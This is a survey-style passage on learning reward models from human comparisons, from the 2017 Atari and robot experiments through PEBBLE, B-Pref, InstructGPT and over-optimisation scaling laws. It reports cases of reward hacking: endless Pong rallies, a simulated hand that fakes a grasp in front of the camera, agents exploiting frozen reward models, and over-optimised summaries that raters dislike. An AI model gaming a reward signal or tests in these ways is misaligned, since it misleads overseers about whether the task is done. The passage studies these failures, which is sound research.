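On Atari, the researchers reduced all rewards to +1, 0 or −1, which removed the problem of scale. The two methods performed differently from game to game, but neither was consistently better.

The ablation does not test rater consistency, the researchers' main reason for using comparisons. They say people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours, but they report no measurements of this. The ablation shows only that comparisons can be easier for an algorithm to learn from, even when the scores are perfect.

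On some tasks, random queries worked better than those chosen by disagreement among the reward networks. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from this method. It also slowed the training of the reward model, so the researchers dropped it and used a single network. Disagreement among a few networks was a poor way to find informative queries, though finding them remained a sensible aim.

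### Endless rallies in Pong

In one ablation, the system collected all its labels at the start of training. The agents performed poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The labels described the play of an untrained agent that moved at random, often missing the ball but seldom winning a point. This may be why the model learned to penalize misses but did not learn enough about winning. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged. Leike and colleagues explain that the model could overestimate the reward in those situations, which encouraged the agent to seek them out. They call the rallies reward hacking because the agent scored well on the reward model without doing what the researchers wanted.

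The Pong rallies resemble the loops in Knox and Stone's grid world, but those loops arose while the trainer was still giving feedback. The rallies came from relying on a model after the feedback had stopped.

Continuing to collect labels helps because the rater sees the agent's current behavior. Once long rallies become common, some queries will pair a clip of a rally with a clip of the agent winning a point. The rater prefers the winning clip, the model's predicted reward for winning rises, and rallies are no longer the best way to earn predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. In 2018, researchers found similar failures in other Atari games when they stopped updating a reward model.

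This suggests that a reward model can replace the rater between queries, but only while the agent's behaviour stays close enough to what people have already judged.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI describes a different problem in its blog post, one that more labels would not have solved. Raters judged videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. DeepMind (2020) used the case as an example of how errors in human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate.

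Once the agent tried a position that looked right, the raters' approval made that position more likely, so the agent needed no concept of deception. The reward model may have predicted the raters' answers well, but it could not learn from them the difference between holding an object and appearing to hold it, because the raters could not see that difference themselves. More raters would have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have made the model more confident.

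The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth and see whether the hand had reached the object. They could do this because someone had noticed the false grasp and understood its cause. OpenAI presents the lines as a solution to this particular problem and does not report how often the false grasp occurred before or after they were added.

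The Pong rallies and the false grasp both count as reward hacking, but they call for different remedies. Further queries would correct the model in Pong, because raters who saw the rallies could recognise them as bad play. Raters needed a better view to recognise the false grasp.

### What the training cost

Christiano and colleagues estimate the cost of training one Atari agent at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour. The computing figure covers about a day on a rented machine that cost around $700 a month. The labour figure covers 5,000 labels, assumed to take 5 hours at the US minimum wage. They argue that, because the two costs are already similar, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The conference version of the paper leaves out both the estimate and the argument.

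The labour estimate is optimistic, since labelling 5,000 pairs in 5 hours requires an answer every 3.6 seconds. At 5 seconds each, the work would take nearly 7 hours and cost about $50. The estimate also leaves out the time contractors spent learning the game and waiting for new clips, any pay above the minimum wage, and the cost of recruiting and managing them.

A larger omission is the work that comes before a successful run, which includes writing the instructions, finding suitable settings and repeating failed runs. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, although a single run of Pong cost him only about $5. One problem with the scaling of rewards and images took him a couple of months to find. The reward model's accuracy, which is the usual check, had looked fine throughout. An experienced team would probably spend less time on such problems, but one successful run is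 still a poor guide to the time and money a working system requires.

The estimate also depends on simulation, where 70 hours of backflip practice takes much less real time and a bad landing does not break the robot. A physical robot would need nearly three days of continuous practice, with someone to repair and reset it. Reducing the number of labels would do little to reduce that time or work.

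Leike and colleagues wrote that raters had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before people could use the method on real-world problems. This is consistent with the cost estimate if real tasks need more labels than Atari games do, or if each label takes longer. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* similarly noted that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would require more feedback and could become expensive.

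Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register that the results so far were limited to very simple environments. To reduce the need for supervision, he suggested learning from unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones, or getting more information from each response. A rater might explain a judgement in words, for example, or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

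## Later tests on Atari and robots

In a game where random play almost never achieves anything, an agent that begins with random moves produces clips that mostly look equally bad, so the reward model learns very little from raters' comparisons. Borja Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 system, addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by first training the agent on recordings of a person playing.

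### Adding demonstrations

The recordings came from an expert game tester, who played three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent used deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network. Before playing, it trained on the recordings, with a penalty whenever the tester's move did not have a clearly higher estimated value than the alternatives. It kept learning from the recordings during the rest of training, which went much as in 2017, with comparisons of clips of the agent playing and a reward model fitted to the answers.

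In some runs the recordings also supplied labels. At the start, the system collected answers on 500 pairs of clips from the pretrained agent. It then matched each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and marked the recorded one as better. This added 1,000 labels to the original 500 without extra work for the rater.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons, most of them answered by the synthetic oracle. With about 1,000 comparisons, agents that also had demonstrations outscored agents trained only by imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them.

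At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the recordings for each game lasted between 12 and 84 minutes. Adding the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but this saving depends on a good player. In Enduro, the recordings held the agent back because agents could learn to play better than the tester. In Breakout, the automatic labels did harm because the tester never used the strategy of sending the ball behind the wall.

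The researchers also give scores for agents that learned from demonstrations and the game's own score:

| Game | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the game's score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
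| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the game score in two games and worse in seven. However, the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of its experience, while the other agents received the score at every step.

Seaquest had the largest gap. The player must surface before the air runs out, but the agent received no signal that a game had ended. It had to learn from the comparisons that dying carried a small penalty, and it gained more by staying under water and shooting. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, because a clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 are both marked only as better than a clip worth 10.

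### Human labels and synthetic labels

Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled clips for one run of each game at each of the two largest label budgets. Their labels produced results similar to the oracle's in most games, better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Random mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors gave the wrong label 5 to 10 per cent of the time, while Christiano and colleagues had assumed 5 per cent. When Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle err at those rates, performance hardly changed in most games but got much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

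The contractors' preferences also differed from the game score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than winning points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive.

Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. A similar preference had helped in Enduro in 2017, when raters rewarded progress towards passing a car. This time it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. More labels from the same raters would not have fixed this, because those labels would have reflected the same preference.

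### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could be used to train a new agent without further feedback from raters. They took the model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its predictions. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

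This is stronger evidence against stopping feedback than the endless Pong rallies. The Pong model was trained only on labels for an untrained agent, while these models were trained on labels from a whole training run and had already been used to train a successful agent. But over short stretches their predictions matched the score only roughly, and the new agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. When labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the score, which occurred especially when the labels were noisy.

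### PEBBLE: better first questions and reused experience

Demonstrations are often expensive to obtain, particularly for robots. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, replaced them with a period of exploration before the first query. During this period the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

r = log(distance to the k-th nearest state in memory)

Before rescaling, the reward is 0.69 for a state 2 units from that neighbour and −0.69 for a state 0.5 units away. After 10,000 steps of this exploration, the agent can produce varied and coherent movements. Exploration reduces the number of labels needed because the first clips show behaviours that a rater can tell apart, which makes the early answers more informative.

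PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The policy-gradient methods used in 2017 learn only from recent behaviour, so they need a great deal of fresh practice. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards. A new label therefore affects what the agent learns from its whole history, and the agent needs less new practice for the rater to judge.

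The 2018 Atari agent had already done something similar by calculating rewards whenever it drew steps from memory. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling significantly improved performance on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, and that exploration improved it further.

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a synthetic oracle and matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The researchers also updated Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer algorithm, PPO. Even with up to 2,100 answers, the updated method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Adding the exploration phase helped this version too on two of the three tasks.

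PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, but it used far more labels. The budgets ranged from 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four tasks and were 25,000 or 50,000 for the other two. At 750 labels an hour, a person would need about 67 hours to provide 50,000.

The researchers then gave the feedback themselves. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017, and taught Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. The comparison with 2017 was not controlled, and in both studies the people who built the system also judged the result.

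In another of their tests, a robot called Walker, trained on the benchmark's own reward, got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both legs. An oracle based on the benchmark's reward would not have corrected the one-legged walk, because it already got the maximum score.

### B-Pref: simulated raters with faults

PEBBLE's main results came from an oracle that never makes mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark that also includes raters with one fault or habit each:

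| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs most when the clips are close |
| Mistake | Picks the wrong clip 10 per cent of the time, however clear the difference |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

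The myopic rater reduces the weight of a step by 10 per cent for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight. The thresholds for skipping and ties are a tenth of the agent's current average reward for a clip of that length, so they rise as the agent improves.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and the PPO method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers did the most harm, and both methods often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic raters. The Stochastic rater follows the formula the reward model assumes, so errors can harm performance even when the model correctly describes how the rater makes them.

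Skipping comparisons and declaring ties did little damage, and on Quadruped, agents trained by the Skip and Equal raters did better than those trained by the oracle. This may be because the oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, which trains the reward model on differences that do not matter. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the myopic rater.

They also tried softening the labels, recording the chosen clip as 0.95 and the other as 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but this helped only marginally. They present this as the correction that Christiano and colleagues used, but the 2017 correction changed the model's prediction, not the label. The difference is greatest for the worst mistakes, which have almost no effect in the 2017 version but keep about 95 per cent of their effect with softened labels. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well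 the original correction works.

The best way to choose queries on Quadruped was to ask about pairs on which the model was uncertain, whether uncertainty was measured by disagreement among networks or by a prediction close to even odds. Choosing pairs to cover a wide range of behaviour was no better than choosing at random, and it took longer. Choosing uncertain pairs had not helped on Atari in 2018 or in PEBBLE's easier walking tasks, so its value seems to depend on the task. In most tasks, it made little difference whether the rate of queries stayed constant, fell or rose.

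Later work on robots still uses these simulated raters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's method of adding mistakes, which it describes as common in earlier research. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) adds experts who consistently give the opposite of the right answer, which earlier methods for handling occasional wrong labels did not address. B-Pref has no rater like the Atari contractors in Pong, whose aim differed somewhat from what the score measured.

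### Asking less, and asking more clearly

Some recent systems need fewer labels because they ask people for a different kind of feedback. *CueLearner* uses relative feedback on how to improve an action, such as "more to the left". In simulated billiards and robot navigation, it needed five to ten times fewer labels than learning from feedback that only scored the action. Programs gave the feedback in those tests, and a person gave it only in a final navigation experiment.

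Other systems vary the timing of their requests for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask only when its learning stalled or got worse. It learned to pick up a cube every time using 13 per cent of its query budget, compared with 27 per cent for an arm that always asked. An arm that asked at random also succeeded every time and used slightly less of its budget than the selective arm, so the test does not show that the timing mattered.

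A third approach is to make the questions easier. The pairs a model is uncertain about are often similar, and people may find them hard to judge. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore selects clips with clearly different motion. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows only three robot movements at a time to limit how much people have to remember. A pilot study found that people, unlike simulated raters, also needed a way to refer back to earlier movements.

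### Testing the gains with people

Methods that improve results with synthetic raters often do so with human raters too, but the size of the gains and the ranking of the methods can change. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, using either synthetic or human labels. The average score across seven datasets was 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most scores barely changed, but the score on one Walker dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also found that its method performed well with human labels on robot-hand and robot-arm tasks, though a rival method did slightly better on one task.

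The true reward can still influence human feedback in tests. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's true total reward above the video, to help with close calls. The paper illustrates one comparison and reports that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in cases like it, because efficient movement can look clumsy. Even so, the experiment is a weak test of unaided judgement because the volunteers could see the score.

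In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a case where the synthetic result was misleading. Their system keeps a range of guesses about what the person values, plans the best route for each, and asks the person to compare the two routes that would be most informative. It also alters the simulated surroundings, for example by changing grass to gravel, to find more informative choices. In simulated navigation, a competing method that showed random routes in random surroundings was competitive with CRED.

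The researchers then asked 25 people to answer six queries per task with each method. In navigation, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.78 for CRED, 0.57 for the random routes, and 0.38 for a third method modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues. The random routes did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. People rated the ease of choosing at 6 out of 7 for CRED and 4.5 for the random routes. On a second task, carrying a cup across a table, CRED also had a higher median than the random routes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

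Tests with synthetic raters can also understate a gain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot arm that first learns from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. The system identifies which aspects of the task the demonstrations neglected, discards what it inferred about them, and focuses its queries on them. In simulation, the robot's reward was 13.0 per cent higher than with standard query selection after five queries and 11.3 per cent higher after ten.

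The gain persisted in a test with 12 people. The researchers also tested a short explanation that told the person which aspect of the task to focus on. Adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it worse in simulation, but with people, explanations significantly improved the learned reward overall, and they helped more when the system also used its improved query selection. The results probably differed because the simulated rater already weighed every aspect perfectly, while people have limited attention. But the study gave the system the correct list of neglected aspects, so it did not test what happens when the robot misidentifies them. The researchers also told people what the robot should do, as Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors, so the result shows how well people can convey a goal they are given, not their own preferences.

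## Scarce feedback: what language-model training kept and changed

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the Atari method to written text. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both projects. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this through *pretraining*, by predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text. It can then continue a given opening, called a prompt.

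The team started with GPT-2, which OpenAI had already pretrained. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. With 5,000 labels for each style, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 to 88 per cent of the time, and using 20,000 labels did not improve the result. Summarising took 60,000 labels, and the model learned mainly to copy well-chosen sentences from the source.

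Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, from brainstorming to translation. Their InstructGPT models went through three stages:

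1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

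### From clips to answers

Each part of the Atari system has a counterpart in text:

| Atari, 2017 | Text, 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| The last four screen images | The prompt and the text written so far |
| A move | The next token |
| A clip of about 1.7 seconds | A complete answer |
| Two clips from different points in the game | Two or more answers to the same prompt |
| A reward for each step, added up over the clip | One score for the whole answer |
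| An agent that begins with random moves | A pretrained model |

The reward model still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, or an extension of it to four options. Raters now compare answers to the same prompt, so they no longer have to allow for a lucky starting position, as they did with clips.

Starting from a pretrained model does the most to reduce how much feedback the system needs. A program that chose tokens at random would write gibberish, and comparing two samples of gibberish would teach the reward model almost nothing. InstructGPT's first stage improves the starting model further by training it on answers written by people, much as earlier work on Atari used recordings of a skilled player.

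The number of labels nevertheless grew:

| Work | Task | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | One Atari game | 5,500 comparisons |
| Ziegler and colleagues | One writing style | 5,000 choices of the best of four |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries, for each set of texts | 60,000 choices of the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
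| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | Written answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 |

Each label also took longer. Stiennon and colleagues report that their labels required thousands of hours of raters' time. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison, while raters in the Atari experiments needed 3 to 5 seconds.

Text raters spend much of their time reading the prompt, so asking about several answers at once takes less time than asking about them separately. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 rankings yield between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These are less useful than the same number of separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted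 after one pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

### The penalty for drifting

Training against a reward can destroy a pretrained model's ability to write. Ziegler and colleagues showed this by rewarding GPT-2 with a program that scored how positive its text was, without penalizing it for departing from the pretrained model. GPT-2 wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

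To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for every answer, an idea they took from earlier work on generating music and dialogue:

R = r − β ln(π ÷ ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the new model assigns to the answer, and ρ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures, in nats, how far the new model has drifted from the starting model.

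Suppose the new model is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose each of the 40 tokens in a summary. The whole summary is then about 11 million times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 16.2. Multiplying by β, which Stiennon and colleagues set to 0.05, gives a penalty of 0.81. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gain in reward offsets this penalty only if the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the new summary to a typical old one at least 69 per cent of the time.

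The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r ÷ β). If the starting model gives a dull answer 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent, and the good one scores 1 point more, a β of 1 raises the good answer's share to 23 per cent and a β of 0.2 raises it to 94 per cent. An answer the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

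The penalty keeps the model's answers varied and close to the kind that raters have judged, where the reward model is most reliable. In the style tasks, it also defined part of the goal, since raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. It does not ensure that the content is good. A coding error once reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, which together produced a model that wrote sexually explicit text in natural sentences, because raters had been told to rate such content lowest.

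The penalty limits how much the language model can change. The 2017 system had nothing comparable, and its agents had no initial skill to protect. It instead used fresh labels to keep the reward model up to date as the agent changed.

### Three earlier answers to scarcity

Text systems still used a reward model in place of the person. In the style tasks, GPT-2 was trained on 2 million continuations. In the training data for the 5,000-label version, raters saw 20,000 continuations, or 1 per cent as many, which is close to the proportion on Atari. For the 2020 summaries, the proportion was about 13 per cent, because raters compared nearly 130,000 summaries and the policy was trained on a million.

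On Atari, the reward model learned to interpret the screen from the comparisons alone. For text, researchers instead start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. The copy already represents language, so the labels only have to teach it what people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this is why style needed so few labels, since earlier work had shown that pretrained models could learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and about code, although more than 96 per cent of its training data was in English and code was rare.

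Returns from further labels diminish quickly. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add a little over 3 points.

In language-model training, raters judge finished answers rather than giving live feedback, which the Atari system had already replaced with feedback on recorded clips. The training therefore has no counterpart to the timing rules in TAMER and COACH.

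Credit assignment remained a problem, but the algorithm now handled it instead of the human trainer. The reward model gives a single score to a summary of up to 48 tokens, without indicating which tokens earned it. PPO trains a second network to predict the final score from the text so far, and uses changes in that prediction to estimate which tokens helped. Stiennon and colleagues initialized this network as a copy of the reward model. They did not discount rewards, so the first token received as much credit for a good ending as the last.

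Language-model training also dropped, at first, the practice of choosing queries by disagreement among reward models. Its record on Atari was mixed, and Ibarz and colleagues had abandoned it. For the 2020 summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and chose "what seemed best at the time". Recent work has brought the idea back. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus for writing the kinds of answers that past comparisons have covered least, so that raters judge those next.

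### How far a fixed reward model can go

The 2017 work also kept collecting labels during training. Text systems often keep the reward model fixed while the policy learns, even though this had led to endless rallies in Pong. Stiennon and colleagues tested the risk by training several policies against one fixed reward model, each with a different drift penalty. Raters then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but further optimisation made them worse while their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, raters tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model favoured.

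Measuring this *over-optimisation* in detail would take too many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

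R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (β here is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty). The first term is the benefit of optimising and the second is the damage. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning the curve is R = d(α − β ln d), with different constants.

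More labels raised the gold score and reduced the damage, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference.

The drift penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without it had the same gold score, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The penalty can still be useful for stopping at a sensible distance, but only if that distance is known.

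Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of labels. They treat training as picking the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of n random draws from such a curve exceeds the average by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. M comparisons can involve no more than 2M answers, so they cannot help the model find anything better than the best of those. A limit on drift, K, also caps the gain, at √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

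√(the smaller of ln M and K)

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 labels to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. The formula also implies that the permitted drift should grow with ln M, or by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in labels. Less drift than this leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and more risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square-root formula fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. It was harder to distinguish from growth in proportion to ln M, which fitted the smallest reward model about equally well. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored answers, and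 did not train a policy.

Both studies measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, so they don't cover cases where the labels themselves are wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

### Whether fresh labels still help

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline label collection. In the online version, raters judged the current model's answers during training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times. As on Atari, labelling slowed over time, and three-quarters of the labels collected during training were scheduled for its first half. In the offline version, raters judged only the original model's answers.

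Online collection made no difference on the style tasks, where the online models won 50 and 52 per cent of comparisons. For summaries, raters preferred the online model on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit, which does not match its results table.) The online models also scored higher on an automatic measure of summary quality, but the researchers warn that this gap could be largely noise, because they could not afford to repeat the runs with human raters. The Reddit results give some reason for caution, since the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time.

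Despite this apparent advantage, the team decided to give up online collection. An error in any part of the system stopped the whole run, researchers could not easily test one part at a time, and the reward model had often been trained on bad labels before anyone noticed them. The team proposed collecting labels in batches instead. Researchers would gather a large set, train the reward model on it, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then repeat the process with the new policy's answers.

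Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, but their breakdown of the final reward model's data implies that only about 23 per cent of the comparisons included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons also came from models trained only to imitate written answers. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems collect all their comparisons in one round, from fixed models.

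Early labels probably stay useful longer in text than they did in Pong, because a pretrained model already writes some good answers and the drift penalty keeps its later answers similar to them.

There is still reason to expect a benefit from repeating the process. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate it. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round covers d ÷ k and the total score becomes

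R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd ln k. Four rounds add 1.39βd, and sixteen add twice that. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Neither assumption was tested.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger advantage. The team, at Google DeepMind, compared four ways of training a language model with 9 billion parameters:

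- offline, with all labels on the starting model's answers
- periodic, with a new reward model and policy trained from scratch after every 25,600 labels
- online, with small updates to both after every 64 labels
- online with exploration, which also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which answers to compare

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Some of this gain comes from more stable training rather than from fresh labels or better queries. Earlier online methods had collapsed after a certain amount of training, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for every answer. They expect a million labels to match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates well beyond their 200,000 training prompts.

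These results do not contradict the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, because the DeepMind system uses earlier labels to choose its queries. Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that the choice of pairs to compare does not depend on anything learned about the answers' quality, and they leave the case where it does to future work.

Other recent studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. *CroCo* (2026) found that comparisons between a model's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. When the answers came from a different model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. This test varied which model wrote the answers, but did not examine the effect of comparing new answers as training proceeds.

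The benefit also seems to depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own answers help mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The 2019 style results fit this pattern, but the summary results fit it less well, unless their apparent gain was noise. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that in any method of this kind, new comparisons can reveal mistakes that a fixed set misses, but only among answers that the model produces.

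### Labels without a rater

A language model can also answer the comparison queries, which makes labels much cheaper. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), for example, the judging model reads a conversation and two possible replies, and is instructed to name the one that better satisfies a given principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". The model's choices can then train a reward model just as a person's would.

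Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, either by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against a set of tests, and use the result as the reward. The language model is then in the same position as the Pac-Man agent, which received a score after every move. The designer's original difficulty also returns, because a test rewards any output that passes, even if it isn't what the designer wanted.

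People still have to choose the principle, supply the solution or write the test, and no solution or test can check whether a story is moving. An automated judge can also be trained on human judgements. The 200,000 labels in the DeepMind experiments came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same rater was used to decide which trained model had done best, so a model that learned to exploit any systematic difference between the rater's preferences and people's would have scored higher for it.

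## Inconsistent raters: what language-model training kept and changed

Two people who compare the same pair of model answers disagree about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they chose at random. Raters in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study agreed in 72 per cent of cases, and those in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT study agreed in 72.6 per cent.

### How often raters agree

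Agreement depends heavily on how different the two answers are. Researchers on the summary project agreed about 65 per cent of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80 per cent of the time when comparing a weaker model's summary with a human-written one. If they discussed the comparisons first, agreement rose to about 95 per cent. This suggests that many disagreements came from oversights rather than differences in taste, although discussion can also make people conform.

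More recent datasets report similar figures. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement between people approaching 80 per cent, and *HREF* (2024) reports about 60 to 74 per cent across its task categories. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two equally common answers, that is about 85 per cent agreement. Its raters were a small group of PhD students who judged each pair by a written criterion, which leaves less room for personal taste than a general question about quality.

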